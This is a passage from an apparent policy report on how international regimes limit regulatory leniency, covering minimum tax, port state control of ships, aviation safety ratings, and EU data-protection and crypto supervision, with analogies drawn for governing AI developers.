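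Several low-tax jurisdictions have responded as the example suggests. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) records that the Isle of Man's tax authority was accepting returns for its domestic top-up tax by November 2026. That month Saudi Arabia announced its own domestic top-up tax, starting in January 2027. This is good evidence that governments changed their laws, but it doesn't show how much profit companies have stopped shifting to low-tax countries.

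The minimum tax deliberately leaves some room for competition. Companies can exclude part of their profit if they have employees and physical assets in the country. If the company in the example could exclude €20 million, the top-up would fall to €8 million, and it would still save €2 million by being there. The tax therefore falls most heavily on profits reported in countries where a company has few employees or physical assets. Research offices and data centres, which governments most want from AI companies, bring the kind of employees and assets that count towards the exclusion.

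### The exemption for American companies

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration objected most strongly to the backstop because it allowed other countries to tax an American group on profits made in the United States. In May 2025 a bill in Congress proposed extra taxes on people and companies connected to countries with "unfair foreign taxes", a term that included the backstop. The following month the G7 agreed in principle to exempt US-parented groups, and the administration then asked Congress to drop the proposal, as Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* recounts.

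Bloomberg Tax's *OECD's 'Side-by-Side' Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025) reported that critics, including China, Germany, France and the UK, warned that the exemption would weaken the tax and put their own companies at a disadvantage. Since the agreement needed consensus, any of them could have blocked it. Estonia and Czechia opposed the deal until December 18, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia, Czechia Drop Opposition to Revised Minimum Tax Deal* (2025). All 147 members of the OECD-led group adopted the package on January 5, 2026.

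American groups no longer face top-up taxes from foreign parent companies' countries or under the backstop, but they still have to pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits. Ireland's bill to adopt the package, for example, keeps the Irish top-up tax for American groups but exempts them from the others, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026).

The United States has its own minimum tax on its companies' foreign profits. The rate is 14%, according to the Atlantic Council's *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on for a global minimum corporate tax*, and it applies to a worldwide average instead of each country separately. Suppose the company in the example is American and also makes €100 million in a country that taxes it at 23%. It pays €28 million in foreign tax on €200 million of profit, which is exactly 14%, so in this simplified case it owes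 no further American tax. Its profit in the low-tax country can therefore still be taxed at only 5%, unless that country charges a domestic top-up.

The exemption thus restores some of the reward for undertaxing American companies. A low-tax country might try to charge a top-up only to companies that would otherwise pay one elsewhere, so that American groups still pay the low rate. As reported in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026), the OECD-led group limited this option in September 2026 by announcing that taxes conditional on another country's top-up would generally not count towards the 15%. It also published a procedure for peer reviews of national minimum-tax laws. Until then, each government had assessed its own law.

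Parker (2025), in *Tax News & Views International Weekly*, described Estonia as the first of several countries to ask for the same treatment as the United States. The package lets any country apply to have its tax system recognised as equivalent, but in mid-2026 the exemption was still available only to groups with a US parent company, according to Mondaq's *How Reforms To Global Minimum Tax Standards Could Impact Dealmaking*. Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax* (2026) reported that an OECD official expected a "handful" of countries to apply for a narrower exemption, which protects a company's profits in its home country from the backstop.

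Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia already had until 2030 to apply the global minimum tax and asked the EU for six more years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Bessent Presses for OECD Deal to Finalize This Week* (2025). Their joint statement cited the administrative burden, but in Bloomberg Tax's *Estonia Seeks More Time, More Agency on Global Minimum Tax* (2025), Estonia's finance minister called the tax a matter of European competitiveness because other major economies were not applying it in the same way. The American exemption strengthened the five countries' argument for delay, but it cannot be the only reason for their reluctance, because they had won their original extension before it.

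Companies might also respond by moving their headquarters to the United States. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises this possibility but reports no cases. The package includes a later review of whether competition remains fair (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*), but a review cannot by itself withdraw a concession that members made under threat.

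The Atlantic Council still considers the deal a success, because the alternative was American retaliation and possibly no minimum at all. Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* finds international tax coordination at least somewhat resilient, since the common forms, the information exchange and the peer reviews remain in place. This seems right for companies based outside the United States. But many of the largest AI developers are American, so an equivalent exemption would leave out many of the companies that an international agreement most needed to cover.

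### Deposits, data centres and missing tests

Deposits are much easier to move than data centres or research teams, so the shift that Johannesen and Zucman measured probably overstates how quickly training and research would leave a country that tightened its rules. Researchers would also struggle to repeat the study for AI, because they would have a few large investments to compare instead of quarterly figures for 1,285 pairs of countries.

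Tax authorities also exchange data that banks already record, such as account balances. An AI regulator that leaves an investigation idle produces no comparable record to send abroad. The closest equivalent to automatic exchange would be to require developers to file test results and serious incident reports in a standard form with their home regulator, which would pass them to the others. A missing filing would then alert other regulators to a possible waiver, even if they had not suspected one. As with bank accounts, the reliability of the information would depend on how well the home regulator checks what companies report.

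The equivalent of a top-up tax is less clear. A country can collect unpaid tax years later and receive much the same benefit, but a safety test is useful only if it happens before the harm. If a developer wants to sell a model abroad, the host country could first require any test that the home government had waived. This would cancel much of the time saved by the waiver, and would not need the home government's agreement. It would not address a dangerous model that the developer used only internally. Testing also costs money, whereas a top-up tax raises it, so host countries would have to charge developers for the work or have some other reason to do it.

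## Joint inspection and blacklists in shipping and aviation

Port authorities inspect foreign ships for faults that the ships' home countries should have caught. The United States and the EU restrict airlines whose home countries have weak aviation regulators. In both industries, the penalty for a government's leniency falls on the companies it supervises when they try to use a foreign port or airport. Inspections have probably made the ships that call at major ports safer, and the largest low-cost registries now do well in inspections. But some small registries still have very poor records, and hundreds of ships fly flags they have no right to use.

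### How ship registries compete

A ship on the high seas has to fly a country's flag, and that country's laws on safety, labour and pollution apply on board. Some countries accept only ships with a real link to them, such as a domestic owner. Others run open registries, which take almost any ship that pays the fee. Critics call their flags "flags of convenience". A Greek company can register a ship in Liberia even if the ship will never go there. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) describes this as a market for ship nationality. Companies in the United States manage two of the largest open registries, Liberia's and the Marshall Islands'.

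Open registries earn fees, and shipowners can save on taxes, wages and safety. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which campaigns against flags of convenience, lists 35 countries that offer them. According to Vuillemey, these countries' share of the world fleet rose from 30% in 1980 to 55% in 2019, measured by carrying capacity. Under a broader definition that adds 15 other open registries, their share of container ships rose from 20% to 82%.

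Vuillemey followed 1,715 large merchant ships over their whole working lives to find out why owners switch flags. Owners were more likely to move a ship to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low and they had more need to cut costs. They also reflagged more of their ships in the three months after losing one at sea, although this result is only weakly significant. Both findings suggest that owners wanted to save money, but neither shows whether they were drawn by lax safety rules or by lower taxes and cheaper crews.

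### Inspection under the Paris Memorandum

Under port state control, the country whose port a ship enters can inspect it, whatever its flag. In 1982 a group of European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) to coordinate these inspections. Its members now include Canada and most of coastal Europe, and other regions have similar agreements. The system works roughly as follows:

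1. A shared database, THETIS, shows each port authority which ships are due for inspection and what inspectors elsewhere in the region found on them, as BIMCO's *The Inspection Regime on Paris MoU* (2018) describes.
2. The system rates each ship as high, standard or low risk, and updates the rating daily. The UK P&I Club, a shipping insurer, lists the factors: the type of ship, its flag, the company running it, the organisation that certified it, and its past deficiencies and detentions.
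3. Inspectors board the ships that are due. A high-risk ship is due again after six months, whereas a low-risk one can usually go two years or more.
4. If inspectors find serious defects, they detain the ship until the owner fixes them or commits to doing so.
5. The result goes into the database and affects the future ratings of the ship, the company and the flag.
6. If members detain a ship repeatedly, they all refuse it access to their ports. Each further ban lasts longer, according to the British government's notice *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026).

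The Paris MoU also publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags. The lists cover every flag whose ships had at least 30 inspections in the previous three years. A flag's place depends on how its detentions compare with a benchmark of 7% of inspections, with a margin for luck. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)).

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its limits were 369 and 433 detentions. Inspectors detained its ships 338 times, which put Panama on the white list. India had a lower detention rate, with one detention in 45 inspections, but it is on the grey list because 45 inspections are too few to rule out luck.

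A ship whose flag state has a poor record gets a higher risk rating and is inspected more often. It can also be banned from ports sooner. Under the EU's 2009 directive on port state control, ships from blacklisted flags were banned after a third detention within 36 months, and ships from grey-listed flags after a third within 24 months. Ships from white-listed flags did not face this ban.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lax registry saves the owner of a worn-out ship $25,000 a year, but ships under its flag get two inspections a year instead of one. If each inspection carries a 30% chance of a detention that costs $100,000, the extra inspection costs the owner $30,000 on average. The owner is $5,000 worse off with the lax flag and has a reason to leave, and the registry loses its fee if the owner does. An owner whose ship never visits a member's port still saves the full $25,000.

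In the formal models, members may leave punishing to each other. The Paris MoU tries to prevent this by assigning each member a fair share of the region's inspections, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023) found that inspections were still spread unevenly across EU ports and that the method for choosing ships was out of date. Ports also compete for traffic, which may give them a reason to be lenient.

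### Whether inspections make ships safer

Inspected ships usually have fewer deficiencies the next time. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, which include 874 repeat inspections. The number of deficiencies was 63% lower at the following inspection. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection is likely to be closer to normal at the next. The worst ships may also have stopped coming to Sweden.

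Accidents are a better measure, but the effect on them is harder to detect. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of casualty records. It found a measurable effect on very serious casualties, but not on less serious ones. *Estimated Incident Cost Savings in Shipping Due to Inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2010) put the average saving from a lower risk of total loss at $74,000 to $192,000 per inspection. The median was $19,000 to $46,000, so a minority of inspections account for much of the benefit. Older and larger ships generally benefited more.

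Inspectors often miss the ships that go on to have accidents. Knapp and van de Velden (2024), in *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests*, analysed about 790,000 inspections worldwide. More than 70% of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 and 2021 had not been inspected, and authorities had detained only 2.5%. The low detention figure could partly reflect success, since repairs make a ship less likely to have an accident, but this cannot explain why most of these ships had not been inspected.

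Knapp and van de Velden also trained models to predict which ships would have deficiencies or be detained. The five most useful predictors were the ship's size, its age, its deficiencies over the previous year, and how long its owner and its safety manager had been in business. The ship's flag was not among them, so a company's own record may be more useful than its home jurisdiction for targeting inspections. Rating flags still serves a separate purpose, to give governments a reason to supervise their ships.

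### Whether registries raised their standards

The largest open registries are now on the Paris MoU's white list. The figures below come from the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and cover 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
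| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 372 | 42 | 11.3% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The ten blacklisted flags account for only about 5% of inspections, even though inspectors visit their ships more often. So few ships with these flags seem to call at European and Canadian ports.

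DeSombre argues in *Flagging Standards* that ship registries have ended up competing at a middling level of standards. Port inspections and union action against badly run ships pushed open registries to raise their standards, while traditional maritime countries relaxed theirs somewhat by creating second registries with lighter rules. This is better than a race to the bottom, although shipowners still gained some leniency from countries that had been strict.

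The lists only partly support DeSombre's account, because they do not show why a flag's record improved. A registry can improve its record by supervising its ships better or by turning away the oldest ones, which then register elsewhere. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied 7,500 vessels and found that those in poor condition were more likely to change flag and to change classification society, the private organisation that certifies a ship's structure and machinery.

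Vuillemey found that a ship was more likely to change its flag, name, owner or operator in the three months after a detention. The probability of a new legal owner rose by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a new ultimate owner, so some companies probably moved the ship to another subsidiary. About 90% of the legal owners of large ships worldwide own only one ship, which protects the rest of the group if that ship causes a disaster.

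The number of blacklisted flags has hardly changed either. The black list had 10 flags in the 2014 results, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015), 13 in the 2019 results, according to Hansa (2020), and 10 again in 2025. Some registries improve and then relapse. Saint Kitts and Nevis moved up to the grey list in 2014, according to Marine Link's *Paris MoU Issues Report on Port State Control* (2014), but is now back on the black list. Port state control appears to have made low standards unattractive to most large shipowners, but demand for them remains.

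### False flags and the shadow fleet

Ships can avoid the system entirely by staying away from members' ports. Many that do belong to the shadow fleet, a group of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance that carry oil for countries under sanctions. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) cites an estimate that the fleet had about 200 ships before Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. By August 2025 the shipbroker BRS counted 1,140 oil tankers in the fleet, more than 18% of the world's total. Many pass through the Baltic Sea, where a spill would harm countries that have little say over how the ships are maintained.

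Some ships no longer have a real registry. Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had identified 587 falsely flagged ships by November 2026, up from 529 in April. Nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags. Fraudsters build websites that imitate real registries or invent registries for countries that have none. The data company Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026).

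A government can close a lenient ship registry and still lose control of its flag, as Tonga did. Tonga opened its international registry to raise money, but closed it in 2002 after Israel stopped a Tongan-registered ship that it said was smuggling weapons. The government decided that the damage to its reputation outweighed the fees. In January 2026 it had to announce that any foreign ship using its flag was doing so fraudulently, according to The Maritime Executive's *Vanuatu Alerts of False Flag Impostor and Starts Investigation* (2026).

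Port inspections are probably not the main cause of this leakage. Windward calculates that about 90% of the tankers using fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions, so most would have a reason to hide even if nobody inspected ships for safety. But an owner who only wanted to avoid repairs could use the same methods.

European governments have had some success by boarding and detaining falsely flagged ships at sea. International law allows warships to board a vessel reasonably suspected of having no nationality, and authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European waters in the first half of 2026. The number of falsely flagged ships carrying Russian oil fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to research described in FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026).

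According to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026), lenient registries dropped many of these ships under Western pressure, leaving them stateless and open to boarding. Dozens then moved to Russia's flag rather than a well-run registry. The Russian flag protects them from being boarded as stateless ships, and Russian warships have escorted some tankers. Pressure that worked on small registries thus drove ships to a large state willing to protect them.

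### Audits and ratings in aviation

Aviation regulators judge their foreign counterparts more directly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and has audited governments' compliance with them since 1999. Its auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its regulator's staffing and training, and how the regulator licenses and inspects airlines and deals with the problems it finds. ICAO publishes results and warns other countries about serious unresolved failings, but it cannot ground an airline.

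The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts airlines from countries whose regulators do not meet International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards. Since 1992 it has put countries whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, into one of two categories. Category 1 means the country's regulator meets the standards, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

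The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, but American airlines could still expand in Mexico. Delta also had to stop selling seats on flights operated by its partner Aeroméxico. Mexico amended its civil aviation law, and FAA experts helped its regulator correct the failings they had found. Mexico had already been downgraded for about four months in 2010, so the first downgrade had not produced lasting improvement.

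The threat of a downgrade can also prompt reforms before the penalty starts. After a critical FAA assessment in September 2013, India's cabinet approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors in January 2014. The FAA still downgraded India 11 days later, and restored its rating in April 2015. Thailand was downgraded to Category 2 in December 2015 and stayed there until April 2025. It had less to lose because its flag carrier had ended its last US route shortly before the downgrade, but its regulator also had a great deal to fix.

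The EU can use its air safety list, first published in 2006, to ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, let the flag carrier Garuda and a few others return in 2009, and lifted the last bans in 2018. Early exemptions are fair to well-run airlines, but they may weaken pressure on the country's regulator, because the airlines with the most influence at home no longer need the regulator to improve.

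These cases are good evidence that governments hire inspectors and change laws to regain access. They are weaker evidence on whether flying became safer, because fatal crashes are so rare that comparing a country's accidents before and after one downgrade would show little, and because airlines were adopting safer aircraft over the same period.

Aviation penalties probably put more pressure on governments than shipping penalties do, because airlines cannot easily change their nationality. Air treaties between two countries usually reserve international routes for airlines that their citizens own and control. A Mexican airline therefore has to press Mexico's government for reform, while a shipowner unhappy with Panama can register in Liberia. The United States also loses little when the FAA imposes its penalty, because American airlines can take over much of the business that foreign airlines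 lose. That makes the threat credible, but it also gives other countries grounds to suspect protectionism.

### Ports of entry for AI models

Host jurisdictions control ports and airports, but a model served over the internet passes through neither, so a regulator would have to act on the companies that connect it to users. It could order app stores, cloud providers and payment companies to stop dealing with a developer, or ban businesses and public agencies from using the model. This would work best against developers that want paying customers. Determined users could still connect through another country or run published weights themselves.

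Host regulators could share test results in a database like THETIS and test models from poorly supervised developers more often. However, a ship's hull changes little between inspections, whereas a developer can replace a model overnight or give inspectors a different version from the one customers use. Regulators would need to test without warning and record exactly which version they tested. They would still miss models that developers use only internally, as European inspectors miss ships that avoid European ports.

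Some proposals for an International AI Organization borrow from the aviation system, in which the host country judges the home country's regulator instead of each product. This approach could cover training and internal use, because an auditor can ask whether the home regulator inspects them. It would also put pressure on developers that cannot easily relocate, much as downgrading a country's regulator puts pressure on its airlines. But the FAA could restrict Mexican airlines knowing that American ones would keep flying to Mexico. Few host countries have a domestic replacement for the most capable American or Chinese models, so shutting those models out would hurt their own businesses much more than the FAA's restrictions hurt American ones.

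## Case histories from data protection, securities, insurance and banking

A company that handles personal data, sells securities or life insurance, or runs a bank usually answers mainly to the regulator in its home jurisdiction, even if most of its customers live elsewhere. In all four fields, regulators have formed networks partly to stop home regulators from being too lenient. The European Data Protection Board has the strongest legal power of the four networks and has used it to raise fines on large technology companies severalfold. However, most of that money is still being contested in court, and the Board has had little power to speed up slow investigations. The other three networks rely on published reviews or the threat of extra inspections, and governments have often accepted their smaller criticisms while keeping the arrangements they cared about most.

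Case histories can show the order of events, who objected, and whether a regulator changed its decision after a network intervened. A single clear case can also refute a general claim, such as that a legal power to override lenient regulators is enough to make them strict. But these cases became well known because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often regulators are lenient or how many lenient offers the networks prevented. Motives are also hard to establish, because a regulator that proposes a small fine may want to keep a company in the country or may believe that the offence was minor.

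| Network | Alleged leniency | Main power | What the network did | What the member did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | Ireland was slow and mild with large technology companies | Binding override | Ordered higher fines and wider investigations | Imposed the fines, but sued over the investigations |
| European Securities and Markets Authority | Malta licensed a crypto company too hastily | Published peer review | Criticised the licensing process | Promised improvements, but opposed more central supervision |
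| National Association of Insurance Commissioners (US) | Some states let life insurers avoid reserve rules | Accreditation of state regulators | Restricted new arrangements after a decade of growth | Kept the existing arrangements |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Large members weakened or delayed capital rules | Published peer review | Gave the EU a poor grade and urged members to finish | The EU kept a major exemption, and delays spread |

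### Ireland and the European Data Protection Board

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. When a company operates in several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main European office becomes the lead authority for cross-border cases against it. This saves the company from dealing with every national regulator separately, but it also lets the company choose its regulator by choosing where to put that office. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok.

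A disputed case goes through these steps:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. Those authorities have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects the objections, it refers the dispute to the Board, on which all the national authorities sit.
4. The Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority.
5. The lead authority issues a final decision to the company and must follow the Board's ruling.

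*5 years* (Ryan, 2023), a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called Ireland the bottleneck of GDPR enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had used "amicable resolution" instead of a full investigation to close 83% of the cross-border complaints it received. Eight large technology companies accounted for 87% of those complaints. Lack of money did not seem to be the main cause, since the DPC's budget was among the five largest of Europe's data protection authorities.

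The DPC's peers also considered it too lenient. According to ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023), the Board had overruled 67% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations and demanded tougher action. It had overruled only one other country, in a single case. The percentage is based on very few decisions, and ICCL had to lower its original figure of 75% after the Board reclassified one of them.

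These figures do not prove that Ireland was lenient to keep technology companies. Some complainants only want a company to delete their data, and an amicable resolution may give them that. Ireland also had to apply a new law to companies with large legal teams. But a country that benefits from hosting those companies has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting them. Lancieri and colleagues believe that the companies captured the Irish regulator.

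### What the override changed

The Board's intervention made a large difference to two Irish cases.

| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) began investigating whether WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, told people clearly enough how it used their data. It sent out a draft decision two years later, and eight other authorities objected. The DPC referred the dispute to the European Data Protection Board on June 3, 2021, and eight weeks later, on July 28, the Board ordered it to increase the fine (Data Protection Commission, 2022). That September, the DPC announced a fine of €225 million, more than four times the amount in its draft (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp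 €225 Million for GDPR Violations*, 2021).

The second case concerned Facebook's transfers of European users' data to the United States, where the data had too little legal protection against government surveillance. The DPC planned to order Meta to suspend the transfers but not to fine it. According to a summary by GVZH, a Maltese law firm, the DPC argued that the order would be enough to make Meta comply, that the legal questions were complex, and that Meta had tried to resolve them in good faith. The Board considered the infringement too serious and too long-lasting to go without a fine. A ban on transfers could have hurt Meta's business more than a fine, so the DPC's position was not obviously lenient. But a company that expects only an order to stop has little reason to comply before it receives one.

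The DPC has fined large technology companies more than €4 billion since 2020, according to the Reuters report *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (Foo and Kar-Gupta, 2026). The Board's intervention in the WhatsApp and data-transfer cases added about €1.4 billion, roughly a third of that total. In a third dispute, the DPC reversed its draft conclusion about the legal basis for Facebook's and Instagram's advertising and fined Meta €390 million. Ireland's large total is therefore weak evidence that it would have been strict without the Board.

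Later Irish cases suggest that the DPC adjusted. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft. The DPC may have learned what its peers would accept and raised its proposals to avoid being overruled again. It may also have become more confident as courts clarified the law and the Board published guidelines on calculating fines. If the first explanation is right, the override affected cases well beyond the few in which the Board used it. The Irish Times (2023) counted only six such cases by January 2023, out of more than 500 cross-border cases.

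The override puts most of the cost on the company rather than on the lenient country. Ireland even receives the fines, which go to its treasury under Irish law. But it loses some of its appeal as a base, because it can no longer promise companies that an Irish decision will be final. Similarly, the minimum tax lets other countries remove the benefit of a low rate without punishing the government that offers it.

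### Courts and unpaid fines

Technology companies have responded by suing. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's decision, but in December 2022 that court refused to hear the case, reasoning that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp should challenge the final Irish decision in an Irish court. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, disagreed on February 10, 2026. It found in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) that the Board's decision left the DPC no discretion and so directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The case returned to the General Court, which still had to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

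By then, more than seven years had passed since the DPC opened its investigation. *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling* (Newman, 2026) reports that the ruling also allowed Meta's challenge to the €1.2 billion fine to proceed. Meta is also contesting the advertising decision and, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, argues that the Board exceeded its powers.

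Of the more than €4 billion in fines, the DPC had collected only €17.5 million by February 2026, or less than half of 1%. Companies had challenged all but two of its completed investigations in court. The companies may still have to pay, and a pending fine of €1.2 billion still matters to a company that has to warn its investors about it. But a company that discounts the future heavily will care less about a penalty it might pay in eight years. The override may add to the delay, because it gives a company a second decision to challenge. Judicial review is still necessary, because a body that could impose fines of this size without it would be dangerous.

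### Slow and narrow investigations

The European Data Protection Board can correct a lead authority's draft decision only after the lead authority has produced one. Until then, other authorities have had to wait, except when taking temporary emergency measures. A lenient regulator could therefore avoid correction much more effectively by delaying its draft than by proposing a small fine.

A regulator can also investigate too little. In 2018, people in Austria, Belgium and Germany complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data for advertising. Other authorities objected to the DPC's draft decisions because it had not examined some possible violations, and the Board ordered it to investigate them. The DPC changed its decisions in other respects but sued to annul these orders. In January 2025, more than six years after the complaints, the General Court ruled for the Board,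 as McCann FitzGerald's *General Court Upholds Broader Role for EDPB in OSS System* explains.

The ruling may leave lead authorities a way around the Board, whose guidelines allow it to widen an investigation that began with a complaint but not one that the lead authority opened on its own initiative. McCann FitzGerald, an Irish law firm, expects lead authorities to consider this when deciding how to open a case. A regulator that wanted to protect a company could open a narrow inquiry of its own before anyone complained. The WhatsApp transparency case and the data-transfer case were both own-initiative inquiries, although there is no sign that the DPC chose this form to keep the Board out.

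A new regulation on GDPR procedure addresses some of these problems. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the lead authority must:

- share important documents with the other authorities within a week of obtaining them;
- send them a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming that it is in charge;
- ask the Board to settle any remaining dispute about the scope of a complaint-based investigation;
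- produce a draft decision within 15 months, or 27 in exceptionally complex cases.

Simple cases have a 12-month limit. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can take temporary measures in its own country. Host regulators can therefore respond to delay, but only after more than a year. This would have made little difference in the WhatsApp case, in which the DPC produced its draft in 24 months.

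Missing a deadline doesn't invalidate the lead authority's later steps. This sensibly prevents a company from escaping a fine because its regulator was slow, but it also weakens the deadline. Arthur Cox (2025), another Irish law firm, notes that courts will consider missed deadlines when someone sues a regulator for failing to handle a complaint. The duty to ask the Board about scope still leaves a gap because it does not cover own-initiative inquiries.

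The regulation covers complaints lodged after April 2, 2027, so the first 15-month deadlines will not expire until about July 2028. A developer may replace an AI model several times in 15 months, so a body that waited for the home regulator's draft would often be judging a system no longer in use. The EU's AI Board, which coordinates national regulators under the AI Act, lacks even the Data Protection Board's power to overrule a draft.

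### Brexit and the competition for London's firms

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the EU's national securities regulators and directly supervises a few types of company, such as credit rating agencies. A financial firm licensed in one EU country can usually serve customers in all the others, an arrangement called passporting. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, firms in London needed a licence from a remaining member to keep this access, and several financial centres competed to host them. In early 2017, Ireland, which others have accused of being soft on technology companies, complained to the European Commission that rival centres were undercutting it by being more lenient with financial firms.

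ESMA issued nine principles that May. National regulators were to examine each firm afresh instead of relying on its British licence, and to reject firms that wanted to open little more than a letterbox in the EU and keep running the business from London. ESMA then created the Supervisory Coordination Network, in which national regulators discussed applications from relocating firms before granting licences. ESMA could not veto a licence, but a regulator that planned to accept a minimal local office had to defend the plan to the regulators that might lose the firm.

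This timing is the network's most useful feature for AI because, in the repeated game, much depends on whether regulators learn of a waiver before a company commits to a site. Regulators could adopt the same practice for large data centres or training projects, provided companies had to apply for permission early enough and members kept commercial secrets confidential.

There is little public evidence on how well the network worked. New Financial, a think tank in London, counted about 440 firms that had moved staff, assets or legal entities to the EU by April 2021. Dublin attracted the most, followed by Paris and Luxembourg, then Frankfurt and Amsterdam. This pattern does not look like a rush to one lax jurisdiction, but firms also chose cities for their language, existing offices and specialised workforces, and might have spread out in much the same way without ESMA. Because the discussions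 were confidential, outsiders do not know how often a regulator withdrew a lenient offer after its peers objected.

### Malta's crypto licences

Crypto companies gained a similar passport when the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) came fully into effect at the end of 2024. Malta had courted the industry for years. Christopher Buttigieg, a senior official at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that the government decided in 2017 to make blockchain another pillar of the economy. The MFSA replied that the industry would need proper rules. More than 180 companies registered at first, but only 13 obtained a licence under Malta's earlier national law, which suggests that Malta did not license everyone who asked.

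Malta's early MiCA licences still worried other regulators. According to the trade site CoinGeek, a senior official questioned how such a small country could approve so many companies so quickly. ESMA organised a fast-track peer review by staff from national regulators, the European Banking Authority and ESMA. The reviewers examined how the MFSA had authorised and begun to supervise one company, which ESMA did not name.

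The reviewers reported in July 2025 that the MFSA fully met expectations for staff and resources, largely met them for supervision, and only partially met them for authorisation. It had granted the licence while material issues remained unresolved, including conflicts of interest, computer security and controls against money laundering. The reviewers thought it should have taken more time. Because the MFSA had enough capable staff, its haste is harder to explain as a lack of capacity than many of the failings that FATF finds in poor countries. It could still have been a misjudgement about one company.

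ESMA could recommend improvements but could not withdraw the licence. The MFSA gave itself until the end of September to carry out the recommendations and asked its own internal auditors to confirm that it had. It also used the review to promote Malta. In a statement welcoming the results, the MFSA emphasised that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall, and its chief executive hoped the review would reassure companies considering a Maltese licence (MFSA, 2025). A published review can help a jurisdiction compete for firms even when it contains serious criticism, especially if most of the grades are good.

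Host regulators were less reassured. In September 2025, the head of France's securities regulator, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, said that crypto companies were looking across Europe for a "weak link" that would license them with fewer requirements. Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025) reported that France might refuse to recognise some licences from other EU countries. Barbat-Layani compared this option to an "atomic weapon" because it would be legally complex and would damage the single market. Members hesitate to use this form of conditional market access for such reasons, and France would also be undermining an arrangement on which its own financial firms rely.

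France, Italy and Austria favored moving supervision of the largest crypto companies to ESMA. In a joint paper published by the Austrian regulator FMA, they objected that MiCA gave ESMA little more than reports from national authorities. The three regulators did not name a lenient country or give examples. France had its own interests, because ESMA is based in Paris and France has long wanted to strengthen it.

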